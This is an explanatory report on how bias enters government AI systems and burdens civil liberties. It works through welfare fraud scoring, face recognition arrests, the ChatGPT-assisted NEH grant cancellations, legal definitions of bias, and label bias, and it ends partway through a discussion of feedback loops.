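# Bias in AI Outputs That Affects Civil Liberties: Where It Comes From and How to Review for It

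## How an AI output comes to affect a person's liberties

Civil liberties are freedoms that limit what the state may do to a person. They include freedom of speech, religion and movement, privacy, and due process, which is the right to a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's freedom or property. Public officials now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help them decide whom to investigate, search, arrest, fund or pay. US federal agencies alone reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 (GovExec, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). An AI output, such as a score or a list of faces, affects a person's liberties only when an official acts on it. If the output is biased, meaning that it systematically favors or disfavors certain people or views, the official's action can have the same bias.

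### Civil liberties and civil rights

People often confuse civil rights with civil liberties. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, distinguishes them in *Federal Civil Rights and Civil Liberties Protections* (2024). Under its definitions, civil rights include legal protections against discrimination in areas such as jobs, schooling and housing, on grounds such as race, sex, religion or disability. Civil liberties are fundamental freedoms like those in the Bill of Rights. *The Difference Between Civil Rights and Civil Liberties*, a university textbook chapter, links the modern idea of civil rights to the Fourteenth Amendment's promise of "equal protection of the laws".

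Roughly, a civil liberties complaint is that the state should not do something to anyone, or not in that way, while a civil rights complaint is that the state treated one person worse than another because of who they are. Police who searched every house in a town without a warrant would violate everyone's liberties equally. The difference has affected how government is organised. GAO found that all 24 major agencies it surveyed had a civil rights office, but only four had an agencywide civil liberties office.

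One AI result can raise both liberty and equal-treatment complaints. Face recognition at a protest may frighten people away from speaking or assembling, which is a matter of liberty even if every match is correct. If the software also misidentifies members of one ethnic group more often than others, equal treatment is at stake too. In April 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting unit, cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, after using ChatGPT, a chatbot, to help pick them. In May 2026, a court ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) that the cancellations violated both the First Amendment, which protects speech, and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

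Officials rely on language models such as ChatGPT, which read and write text, on risk models, which score people from records, and on matching systems, which compare faces. The path from a human choice to an official's action differs for each.

### Risk models: from old files to a score

A risk model is a formula that turns facts about a person into a numerical score. Its builders start with old cases. Each case has features, such as income or address, and a label, the recorded outcome the model should predict. During training, software adjusts the formula until its scores fit the labels as closely as possible. The office then applies the formula to new people and picks a threshold, the score above which the system flags a person for attention.

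The label a model is trained to predict is usually a proxy, something measured in place of what the office using the model wants to know. A benefits office wants to know who commits fraud, but its files record only the people investigators found to have committed it. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the standard example from policing, where builders use arrests as a proxy for crime. If police patrol one district more heavily than another, the same amount of crime produces more arrests there, and a model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate the district's residents as more dangerous than they are.

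An invented example helps with the remaining terms. A benefits office screens 1,000 people for fraud. Suppose that an all-knowing observer could tell us that 50 of them are committing fraud and 950 are honest. The base rate, meaning how common the outcome is in the group, is then 5%. The model flags 135 people:

| | Committing fraud | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (true positives) | 95 (false positives) | 135 |
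| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a person whom the system wrongly flags, and a false negative is a person it should have flagged but did not. This model flags 80% of the people committing fraud and 10% of honest people. Of the 135 people it flags, 95, or 70%, are false positives. This share is high because the base rate of fraud is low. Only 50 of the 1,000 people are committing fraud, so the model flags 40 of them and 95 of the 950 honest people. If half of the 1,000 were committing fraud, the same model would flag 400 of them and 50 honest people, and only 11% of its flags would be wrong.

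The office could raise the threshold, and the system might then flag only 19 honest people, but it would also flag only 25 of the 50 people committing fraud. Unless the scores separate the two groups completely, any threshold trades one error against the other, and somebody has to choose how many honest people may come under suspicion for each fraud caught.

A real office could not fill in this table, because nobody investigates the 865 people below the threshold. The ten false negatives among them look the same in the files as honest claimants. If the office later trains a new model on those files, it will include those ten people as examples of honest claimants.

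Amsterdam built a system of this kind, called Smart Check, to screen welfare applications. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness* (a machine translation of the Dutch for "worth investigating"), lists the 15 data points the system used, which cover home address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and published its analysis as *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city took the model's labels from past investigations and admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect foreigners, the model would have learned that bias. The designers left out gender and ethnicity, but they knew that some of the 15 data points might correlate with them closely enough to stand in for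 them.

Another problem was that more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the actual population. The system flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. When the city tried it on live applications in 2023, investigations went up, but the chance that an investigation would find a real problem barely changed. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold had been too low. The city shelved the project that November.

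According to the Algorithm Register, when Smart Check flagged an application, one enforcement employee checked whether it deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third, from another department, decided on benefits. The flag alone therefore did not deny anyone benefits. But before that decision, the investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. An honest applicant could go through all of this and still receive the benefit, so counting only wrongful refusals would miss the intrusion on privacy.

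### Matching systems: from a photograph to a suspect

Face recognition software has three parts, as the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) explains. A detector finds the face in a picture, crops it and shrinks it, often to as little as 112 by 112 pixels. A feature extractor then converts this image into a template, which is a list of numbers. The extractor is a neural network, a many-layered calculation that developers tune on photographs of many people until two pictures of the same person yield similar templates and pictures of different people do not. Last, a comparator computes a similarity score from two templates. The result is always a degree of likeness rather than a yes or no, because no two photographs of a face are identical.

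In a police search, an officer submits a picture of an unknown person, and the system compares it with a database and returns a ranked list of candidates. The officer or the agency sets the maximum length of the list and the minimum score a candidate needs. In British searches, more than one officer typically judges the candidates, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025).

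The terms from the fraud example apply here too. A false positive is a match to the wrong person, and a false negative is a failure to return the right one. The base rate is the share of searches in which the wanted person is in the database. If the police have never photographed the culprit, a system with no threshold will still return the most similar faces, and every candidate on the list will be innocent.

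Bias can come from the training photographs, since developers rarely train face recognition software on images from the setting where police will use it. It can also come from the database, which holds people the police have photographed before. Accuracy depends heavily on the photograph. The best algorithms of 2023 found the right person in 99.9% of searches of a 12-million-face mugshot database, but those were standardised photographs of cooperative subjects, and the National Academies report that accuracy falls sharply without these conditions. Error rates can also vary by demographic group, though the differences have been shrinking.

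How much a person is harmed depends on what an officer does with the list of possible matches. In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge has refused to dismiss Osorio's suit against the detective, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The case is at an early stage, and the claim that the detective relied on the match alone is still an allegation. According to the complaint, department policy already allowed officers to use a match only as a lead. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports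 over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

In its AI ethics principles, the US Intelligence Community calls for human judgment, especially where an action could deprive people of constitutional rights or interfere with their civil liberties. Florence had a similar rule, but if the complaint is right, the rule did not protect Osorio.

### Language models: from a prompt to a letter

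A company trains a language model on a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and then usually adjusts it using people's ratings of its answers. The user types a prompt, which contains the instructions and material for the task, and the model generates a reply. An office can use the model without collecting old cases or choosing its own labels. The wording of the prompt determines much of what the label and threshold determine in a risk model, and one employee can write the prompt in a minute.

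The NEH case shows the whole path. NEH staff had already rated their grants for any connection to "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which the new administration had ordered agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox of DOGE wanted more grants to cancel, so he went back to those the staff had marked "not applicable". For each one, he gave ChatGPT the short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The reply had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and, as McMahon records, did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it. The words "at all" acted as a very low threshold. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments to change their building codes.

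Fox copied the answers into the lists of grants to cancel. NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had produced the explanations. He objected that some of the grants showed no DEI component, but Fox and a colleague overruled him. DOGE then sent the termination letters under McDonald's name. One version said that the recipient's grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and included nothing about the particular project. A scholar whose grant ChatGPT had misclassified could not have learned from that letter that there was a mistake to contest.

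Bias could enter this process at several points. Fox chose the purpose and the question. The descriptions were short and left out most of each project. ChatGPT applied whatever associations with "DEI" it had learned in training. A better model would have helped with the plastics grant, but it would not have changed the decision to punish a subject matter, and might have carried out that decision more thoroughly.

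### Why the point of entry matters

Suresh and Guttag use a story about two colleagues to show why tracing these paths is useful in practice. An engineer finds that a smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her co-worker has a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable, trained on ratings by human assessors, and it rarely picks women. He also collects more records of women, but his model doesn't improve because the ratings in the new records are biased in the same way.

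The smile detector's problem was misreading, which means it got its data wrong. The hiring model had inherited bias, which a system takes over from human records, choices, text or ratings and would show even if it did its assigned task perfectly. The two problems can look identical in the results, and a system may have both. A system's flags also create a feedback loop. Officials use them to decide whom to investigate, and the findings become labels in later data, so a group that officials watch more closely will seem to misbehave more.

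### One error, many offices

A prejudiced caseworker harms the people whose files they handle. Another caseworker may be fairer, and someone else hears the appeal. Much of that variety is lost when offices share one system. Suppose that most of the 95 honest people flagged in the invented example had moved house twice in a year, and that ten offices use the same model to screen 1,000 similar people each. Together they will wrongly flag about 950 people, mostly recent movers. Someone who moves to another town to start again will be screened by the same model there. Agreement among the ten offices is also little evidence that a flag is correct, since they all use the same calculation.

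Fox asked ChatGPT the same question about more than 1,100 grant descriptions. In the Netherlands, the tax authorities used one national system to select childcare benefit applicants who were supposedly likely to submit inaccurate claims. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authorities suspended these parents' benefits and investigated them. The authorities also had to show that the money they seized covered the cost of fraud detection, which gave them a reason to keep seizing money whether or not the accusations were correct.

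Sharing a model also has an advantage, because one model is far easier to examine than the habits of a thousand caseworkers, and a corrected prompt or threshold takes effect everywhere at once. The correction helps later applicants, but it doesn't help the people the old version flagged unless somebody goes back through their files.

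## Which biases are improper

Every useful AI system favors some results over others. The fraud screen in the invented benefits office is meant to flag some claimants and not others, and a screen with no leaning would flag people at random. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, call this leaning "positive-tendency bias" and illustrate it with two identical dice, both weighted to land on six. A gambler who secretly uses one of them cheats the other players. The other is made by students whose teacher has promised a better grade for rolling sixes by any method they like, and they cheat nobody. The dice differ only in what people use them for and in whether everyone affected knows about the weighting.

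The comparison is limited because the people the state screens have rarely agreed to the rules. A definition for public officials has to specify which harms count.

### The intelligence agencies' definition

One such definition comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), a guide for staff of the CIA, the National Security Agency and the other US spy agencies. It first acknowledges that the agencies build in some biases on purpose. They design models and choose data to screen out irrelevant information, focus on particular foreign intelligence targets, and limit the collection and use of information about "United States persons", who are mainly citizens and permanent residents. This last bias protects a civil liberty because it keeps the agencies out of Americans' private lives.

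The framework then defines "undesired bias" as bias that could make analysis less valid or reliable, harm individuals, or affect civil liberties, for example by letting the government interfere unduly with what people say, how they worship, where they travel or what they keep private. This definition covers more than a civil liberties review needs. A model that always undercounts a foreign army's tanks has an undesired bias, but it doesn't burden anyone's freedom. This report uses "improper bias" more narrowly, to mean a systematic tilt in a system's results that wrongly harms people or burdens their liberties.

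One weakness of the definition is that the framework does not explain what to do about a bias that is both intended and harmful. For example, an agency could deliberately concentrate on "specific foreign intelligence targets" and choose them by religion. That bias would serve the mission but still intrude on worship. Under the framework, agencies should reduce undesired bias only as far as practicable without undermining the AI's "efficacy and utility", and one of the questions for staff is how much bias they are willing to accept.

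According to the framework, undesired bias can enter at five stages. In the benefits office they would look like this:

- Data collection: the office keeps detailed files only on people whom investigators once suspected.
- Feature extraction, which turns raw records into the facts a model uses: a programmer reduces a complicated housing history to "moved twice this year".
- Curating and labeling data: caseworkers mark a confused answer as a dishonest one.
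- Model selection and development: the designers pick the formula that catches the most fraud and ignore whom it wrongly flags.
- User training: the office teaches its staff that a flag is as good as proof.

Emory and Grossman say bias starts earlier, before anyone collects data, when people frame the problem and choose the system's objective. The framework asks staff whether they need AI for the goal at all, but its list of stages omits the goal. The list also omits the prompt, where much of the trouble with language models now starts.

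### Whether the framework still applies

The framework is, in its own words, a guide and "not a checklist", so its legal weight must come from elsewhere. The U.S. Code's *Title 50* requires the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies, to keep their AI policies consistent with the framework's principles "or any successor guidance". ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the Director's office signed in January 2025, also instructs agencies to adhere to the framework or its successor.

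On June 5, 2026, President Trump issued a new memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It rescinds the previous administration's memorandum, known as NSM-25, "and associated guidance", and orders the intelligence agencies to update their policies to match. It does not name the 2020 framework, which is hard to count as guidance associated with NSM-25 because it is four years older. The agencies' *AI Ethics* page still listed the framework in July 2026, but this is weak evidence that the framework is still in effect, because the page also listed the companion document to the rescinded NSM-25.

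The framework most likely remains in force under the statute until the Director issues a successor. One may be coming, since the Director's office was already developing a policy framework to speed up AI adoption in March 2026, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026). Meanwhile, the current framework has lost some of its support, because ICD 505 tied the agencies' impact assessments and minimum risk practices to NSM-25, and the June memorandum gave officials 90 days to write a replacement policy.

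### Sorting biases by origin

*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) sorts biases by where they come from, while the intelligence framework looks at what a bias does. The paper was written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency.

Systemic bias comes from institutions whose procedures favor some groups over others. It can arise without prejudice, since most people may just be following the existing rules. Statistical bias comes from errors in the data or the calculation, typically because the sample does not represent the population. Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts people use when they judge a case or fill in missing information, including when they read a machine's output. Schwartz and colleagues warn that knowing about these shortcuts does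 not bring them under control. They also think organisations focus on statistical bias, which engineers can measure, and neglect the other two.

The three categories help in looking for causes, but they do not determine whether a bias is improper. A statistical bias that is a nuisance in a film recommender can put someone in jail if it occurs in a police database. A single result may also have all three origins. Amsterdam's welfare model had a human bias because it learned from caseworkers' subjective labels, and a statistical bias because its training cases did not resemble the real population. If the caseworkers had followed an office policy of suspecting foreigners, the model would have had a systemic bias as well.

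### Four different complaints

People who call a system biased may mean any of several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

In statistics, bias means average error. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish random error, which balances out over many cases, from bias, which consistently pushes results in one direction. Software that overstates every claimant's income by 10% is biased in this sense even if it treats all groups alike.

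Average error can look acceptable while one group bears most of the mistakes. The invented fraud screen wrongly flagged 95 of 950 honest people, or 10%. Suppose that 190 of those honest people were recent immigrants:

| | Honest claimants | Wrongly flagged | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent immigrants | 190 | 57 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 760 | 38 | 5% |
| Total | 950 | 95 | 10% |

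An honest immigrant is six times as likely as another honest claimant to face an investigation, but the overall figure of 10% doesn't show this difference. This is unequal error between groups. There are several ways to measure it, and they can conflict.

Unequal treatment because of a trait is a different complaint, about how the system handles a particular person. A reviewer can test for it by changing only the nationality in one claimant's file and running the file again. If the score changes, the system is treating people differently because of nationality. The screen in the table might pass this test because it never receives anyone's nationality and adds points for moving house, which recent immigrants do more often.

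Finally, a system may penalise people for a viewpoint or a religion. This resembles unequal treatment, and religion belongs under both headings, but the harm can also reach people whom the system never flagged. People can't change where they were born, but they can stop attending a mosque or criticising the mayor, and some will if they believe that a system is watching for it. Those people will not appear in a table of errors. The court in the humanities grants case found that the same cancellations violated both free speech and equal protection.

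### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law has names for two kinds of unfairness. Schwartz and colleagues summarize disparate treatment as treating someone less favorably than similar people because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking policy disproportionately harms a group with such a characteristic. Adding points for nationality would be disparate treatment, while adding points for moving house, with the results in the table, could be disparate impact.

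An unequal result alone does not break the law. In *When Machines Discriminate*, a defense of the doctrine, Bains explains that a system with such an effect is unlawful unless it serves a substantial and important interest and could not be designed in a less discriminatory way. The benefits office would argue that catching fraud is important. The dispute would then be about whether a model without the house-moving feature could catch about as much fraud while flagging fewer honest immigrants.

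Courts have used various statistics as initial evidence of discrimination. Under a federal hiring guideline, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A screening tool that passes 50% of men and 35% of women would fall below this threshold, because 35 is 70% of 50. Group averages can miss disability discrimination. A video identity check might work well for disabled claimants overall and still exclude a person whose facial paralysis the software cannot handle. Schwartz and colleagues note that disability law treats this as a separate wrong, called "screen out".

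The federal government reversed its policy on disparate impact in 2025. In April, Executive Order 14281 set out to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination complaints, told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025). In December, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. The department had applied the old rules for over 50 years, and it took no public comment before dropping them.

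Other agencies followed in 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule in April ending its use of disparate impact in lending cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) changed its Title VI rules in June, and LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports that the Department of Health and Human Services did the same in July. The housing department had proposed a similar repeal in January, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

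The government's main legal argument is that Congress prohibited only intentional discrimination in Title VI. The government also makes a practical argument that deserves a serious answer. In an opinion described by HR Dive, the Justice Department argued that fear of liability may push organisations into basing decisions on race to achieve acceptable statistics. Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* quotes the department as saying that organisations should be judged "on their actual conduct, not on statistical outcomes".

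Bains replies that most AI systems are not designed to discriminate, and that outsiders often cannot inspect their data or design, so a law that reaches only intentional discrimination will miss most of the harm. The threat of liability also gives developers a reason to test their systems. Whether correcting a bias means deciding by origin depends on the remedy. An office that sets an easier threshold for immigrants is deciding by origin, as the government fears, but one that drops a useless feature is not, even if it had to look at people's origins to discover that the feature was harmful. The administration's own advice has been inconsistent. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* notes that in July 2025 the Attorney General recommended that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria.

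Bains maintains that disparate impact "remains the law". This is largely right for employment, because Congress wrote the doctrine into the job discrimination statute and workers can still sue. Title VI covers police forces and benefits offices that take federal money, but the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce its disparate-impact regulations. Enforcement therefore depended on the agencies that have now given it up. The intelligence agencies' rules may narrow as well. ICD 505 prohibits "unlawful discriminatory bias", which covers less as the government considers fewer kinds of bias unlawful, whereas the older framework's "undesired bias" does not depend on legality.

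### Would a perfect system still have the tilt?

Once reviewers decide that a bias is improper, they still need to work out how to fix it. To do that, they can ask whether the bias would remain if the system did its assigned task perfectly. If so, the bias is inherited. Otherwise, the system is misreading its data or its instructions.

The answer depends on stating the task as the system received it. Amsterdam's model had the task of predicting which cases investigators would have marked, regardless of what the city hoped it was predicting. If a reviewer writes the task down as "find the people who need investigating", they will mistake every fault in the labels for a fault in the model and ask the engineers to repair something that is working as designed. "Perfectly" means as well as anyone could with the information supplied, since no formula can determine for certain from an address and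 a bank balance who is lying.

Some cases strain the test.

Suppose a benefits office has flawless records, which show fraud among 6% of claimants from one country and 4% of everyone else. A model that receives ethnicity or nationality will use it to make more accurate predictions. Even the best possible model would give an honest claimant from that country a higher fraud score than an otherwise identical claimant from elsewhere, so the bias is inherited, in this case from the designers' choice to supply the trait. It is also improper, because the state is putting someone under suspicion for what other people did, and 94% of claimants from that country are honest. Emory and Grossman write that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias. This case seems to be a counterexample, at least if statistical bias means inaccuracy.

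The software that overstates everyone's income by 10% is a case of misreading, because a perfect version would report the correct figure. This bias is improper even though it singles out no group and would pass any comparison between groups. If the limit for benefits is $1,500 a month, a claimant who earns $900 still qualifies when the software reports $990, but one who earns $1,400 is wrongly refused because the software reports $1,540. If the errors were random, some too high and some too low, the software would not be biased, but the people it wrongly refused would have just as good a reason to appeal.

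The clearest case of inheritance is a system that carries out a biased order exactly. If an official asks a language model to find every grant application that mentions Islam so that the office can reject them, a perfectly accurate model will find them all. A less accurate model would miss a few and do less harm. Accuracy testing cannot help here because the fault is in the request.

The two sources are often mixed. Imagine two districts with 10,000 residents each and the same amount of crime. Police have photographed 2,000 people in the first district and 500 in the second, and their face recognition software is twice as likely to mistake any one of the first district's faces for a stranger's. Innocent people in the first district will get about eight times as many false matches, because four times as many of them are on file and each is twice as likely to be mismatched. Perfect software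 would produce no false matches. But if culprits are as likely as their neighbors to be on file, it would still identify 20% of the first district's culprits and only 5% of the second's. That gap comes from past policing, and better software will not close it. Even after a vendor had eliminated the false matches, the first district's residents could truthfully say that the police still watch them more closely.

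### The dispute over "neutral" AI

Governments and their critics also disagree about which tilts count as bias, and the sharpest recent dispute is over politics. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two "unbiased AI principles" for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first is truth-seeking, which means a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means a model should be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and its developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

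There is a reasonable case for such rules. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and of America's Founding Fathers, giving users false pictures because of an adjustment they had not requested. If many offices rely on one company's model, the politics of a company that voters did not choose could influence official work throughout the government. A government is also entitled to specify what it buys, and the order allows a slant if the vendor discloses it.

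The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the order would press companies to fit their models to the administration's views and to abandon work against racial and gender bias. The order's wording gives that objection some support, because it names one ideology as its example of dogma. Companies that want federal contracts therefore have more reason to remove slant toward that ideology than to look for slant in the other direction. Companies tend to sell much the same models to everyone, so the order could also affect people who have no dealings with the government.

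The June 2026 memorandum on national security extends the idea by forbidding the military and the intelligence agencies to develop or use AI to censor free speech, "embed ideological bias" or carry out unlawful surveillance. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. It defines eleven terms but not "ideological bias". The privacy group EPIC called the memorandum's assurances about constitutional rights "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

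In December 2025, Congress told the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing AI models, including for fairness. It added that nothing in those provisions authorises an intelligence official to direct a vendor to alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint", according to the text in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2026). The clause only limits how officials may read the new provisions, and it does not apply outside the intelligence agencies.

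Every language model has some leaning, whatever its settings, which is a difficulty for both sides. When a user asks whether a tax is fair, the model can refuse, list arguments or pick a side, and the developer has to decide which. Emory and Grossman observe that any correction for bias reflects the assumptions of the people who make it. This is true whether a company adjusts its model toward diversity or away from it. A more modest standard, which is easier to check, is that the model should apply the same rules when a user changes only the party or religion in a request. Applying this standard still takes judgment, because two parties' factual claims may not be equally true.

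Rules about the model also don't restrict what a user can ask it to do. The unbiased AI principles allow partisan judgments that a user prompts, so a model that satisfied both principles could still have sorted the humanities grants by their connection to DEI.

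## Bias inherited from records of human decisions

Most risk models learn from records that officials kept for other purposes. Police recorded arrests to prosecute people, and benefits offices recorded suspected fraud to recover money. Neither was trying to measure how much crime or fraud there was. A model trained on these records reproduces the habits of the people who kept them, and it does so more closely the better it learns.

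### Label bias

Label bias occurs when the recorded outcome differs systematically from the outcome that matters. In a simplified hypothetical example, two districts, Northside and Southside, each have 1,000 people who have recently left prison. In both districts, 20% of them commit another offense. Police patrol Southside more heavily, so they detect 60% of offenses there and only 30% in Northside. Each reoffender commits one offense, and police arrest nobody wrongly.

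| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 200 | 200 |
| Share of offenses police detect | 30% | 60% |
| People rearrested | 60 | 120 |
| Reoffending rate in the records | 6% | 12% |

A model that learns these records accurately will rate Southside's residents as twice as dangerous as Northside's. If the district is the model's only input and the parole office imposes a curfew on everyone whose predicted risk is above 10%, the office will put all 1,000 people in Southside under curfew, including the 800 who will never offend again, and nobody in Northside. The usual accuracy check would not reveal the problem, because the model predicted that 12% of Southside's group would be rearrested and 12% were.

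The damage comes from the difference between the two detection rates. If police detected 30% of offenses in both districts, the model would predict 6% for both. That would be far too low, but it would not rank either district above the other.

Detection rates do differ in practice. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites two studies that measured the underlying behavior separately from police records. One used surveys and street observation in Seattle and found that the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. The other used mobile phone movement to estimate driving speeds and found that speeding tickets varied between neighborhoods even after accounting for actual speeding. Most crimes have no such independent measure, so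 an agency usually cannot work out how biased its own labels are.

Records also have gaps where an official's decision prevented the outcome, a problem known as selective labels. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have offended if released. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists this among several ways a recorded outcome can differ from what the decision-maker cares about. Another is that the decision may change the outcome. A patient who joins a treatment program may become healthier but cost more, and a model trained on costs would count that as a bad result.

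### When more information makes a prediction worse

Builders of risk models often include every feature they have, assuming that an extra feature will either help or make no difference. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that this assumption fails under label bias. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and past arrests. Suppose also that, among people of the same age with the same number of past arrests, those in heavily policed neighborhoods are more likely to be rearrested but less likely to reoffend. Adding neighborhood to the model will then improve its prediction of rearrest but worsen its prediction of offending. The same happens if neighborhood is unrelated to offending.

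For average squared error, their theorem comes down to a short formula:

Error with the feature − error without it = V − 2C

V is how much the feature makes predictions vary among people who are otherwise alike, and it can't be negative. C is how much those predictions rise and fall with actual offending among the same people. The feature must increase the error when C is zero or negative, and it can also increase the error when C is positive but small. In a linear model, the feature increases the error whenever its covariance with rearrest is more than twice its covariance with offending.

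In the Northside and Southside example, C is zero. Without district as an input, the model predicts 9% for everybody, which is 11 points below the true rate of 20%. With district included, it predicts 6% for one district and 12% for the other, which are 14 and 8 points too low. The average error is still 11 points, but the average squared error rises from 121 to 130. The model also now ranks one district above the other, even though people in both behave the same way.

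People in a heavily policed area could be less likely to reoffend than people elsewhere with the same record, because each arrest there reflects fewer offenses. Suppose a man in each district has three past arrests. Three arrests suggest about ten offenses where the detection rate is 30%, but only about five in Southside, where it is 60%. If past behavior is a guide to future behavior, the Southside man is less likely to reoffend. But he is more likely to be caught if he does, so a model trained on rearrests will add points for his address when it should subtract them.

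Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on 25,918 felony cases from arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Their simpler model used age and the number of past arrests. The fuller model also used whether the arrest took place in a police district with disproportionately many arrests. They trained both on real rearrests, but nobody knows who actually reoffended, so they simulated it. They gave each person a probability of offending based on age, past arrests and an adjustable neighborhood effect. Then they paired simulated offenders with non-offenders and checked how often each model gave the offender the higher score.

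The simpler model did better when the neighborhood number was negative, and the fuller model did better when the number was positive enough. The theory predicts this result, but the result doesn't show which situation the county is in. A police force that wants to include location in its model has to make an assumption about crime that its own data can't confirm. The researchers recommend trying a range of plausible assumptions to see whether the choice of features depends on them.

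### Health spending in place of illness

A health-care case provides better evidence because researchers could observe both the proxy and something close to the truth. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial system that health providers used to choose patients for extra care. The system predicted how much each patient would cost. Sicker people tend to cost more, but Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally ill white patients. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

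The bias came from the decision to treat spending as a measure of need. It could have arisen without anyone entering a prejudiced judgment, even if every cost figure was correct and the system predicted costs perfectly. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that the researchers reduced the bias by 84% when they stopped predicting cost alone. A later analysis, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, compared the Black and white patients whom each label would place in the high-risk group. These patients differed significantly by race when the label was cost, but the difference disappeared when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Differences remained among lower-risk patients even with the chronic-conditions label.

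Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the same data, built to protect patients' privacy, to test what an office could do if it had only the cost figures. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every program size, the smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also enrolled more Black patients.

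*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the original study covered one algorithm at one academic medical center, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. The method is also hard to transfer to policing, because hospitals record illnesses as well as bills, but police forces have no separate record of undetected crimes.

### Feedback loops

So far, we have treated the records as fixed. In a feedback loop, they change in ways that depend on how closely officials follow the model's predictions.

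Suppose Northside and Southside have the same amount of crime, but last year's police records show 40 offenses in Northside and 60 in Southside. The police have ten patrols, and each will find ten offenses a year wherever it goes. If the chief sends all ten to the district with more recorded crime, Southside's total grows to 160 after one year and 260 after two, while Northside's stays at 40. Southside's share of recorded crime rises from 60% to 87%. If the chief instead divides the patrols in proportion to the records, four go to Northside and six to Southside. After a year the totals are 80 and 120, so Southside's share is still 60%, and it will stay there every year the chief uses this rule, even though the districts have the same amount of crime.

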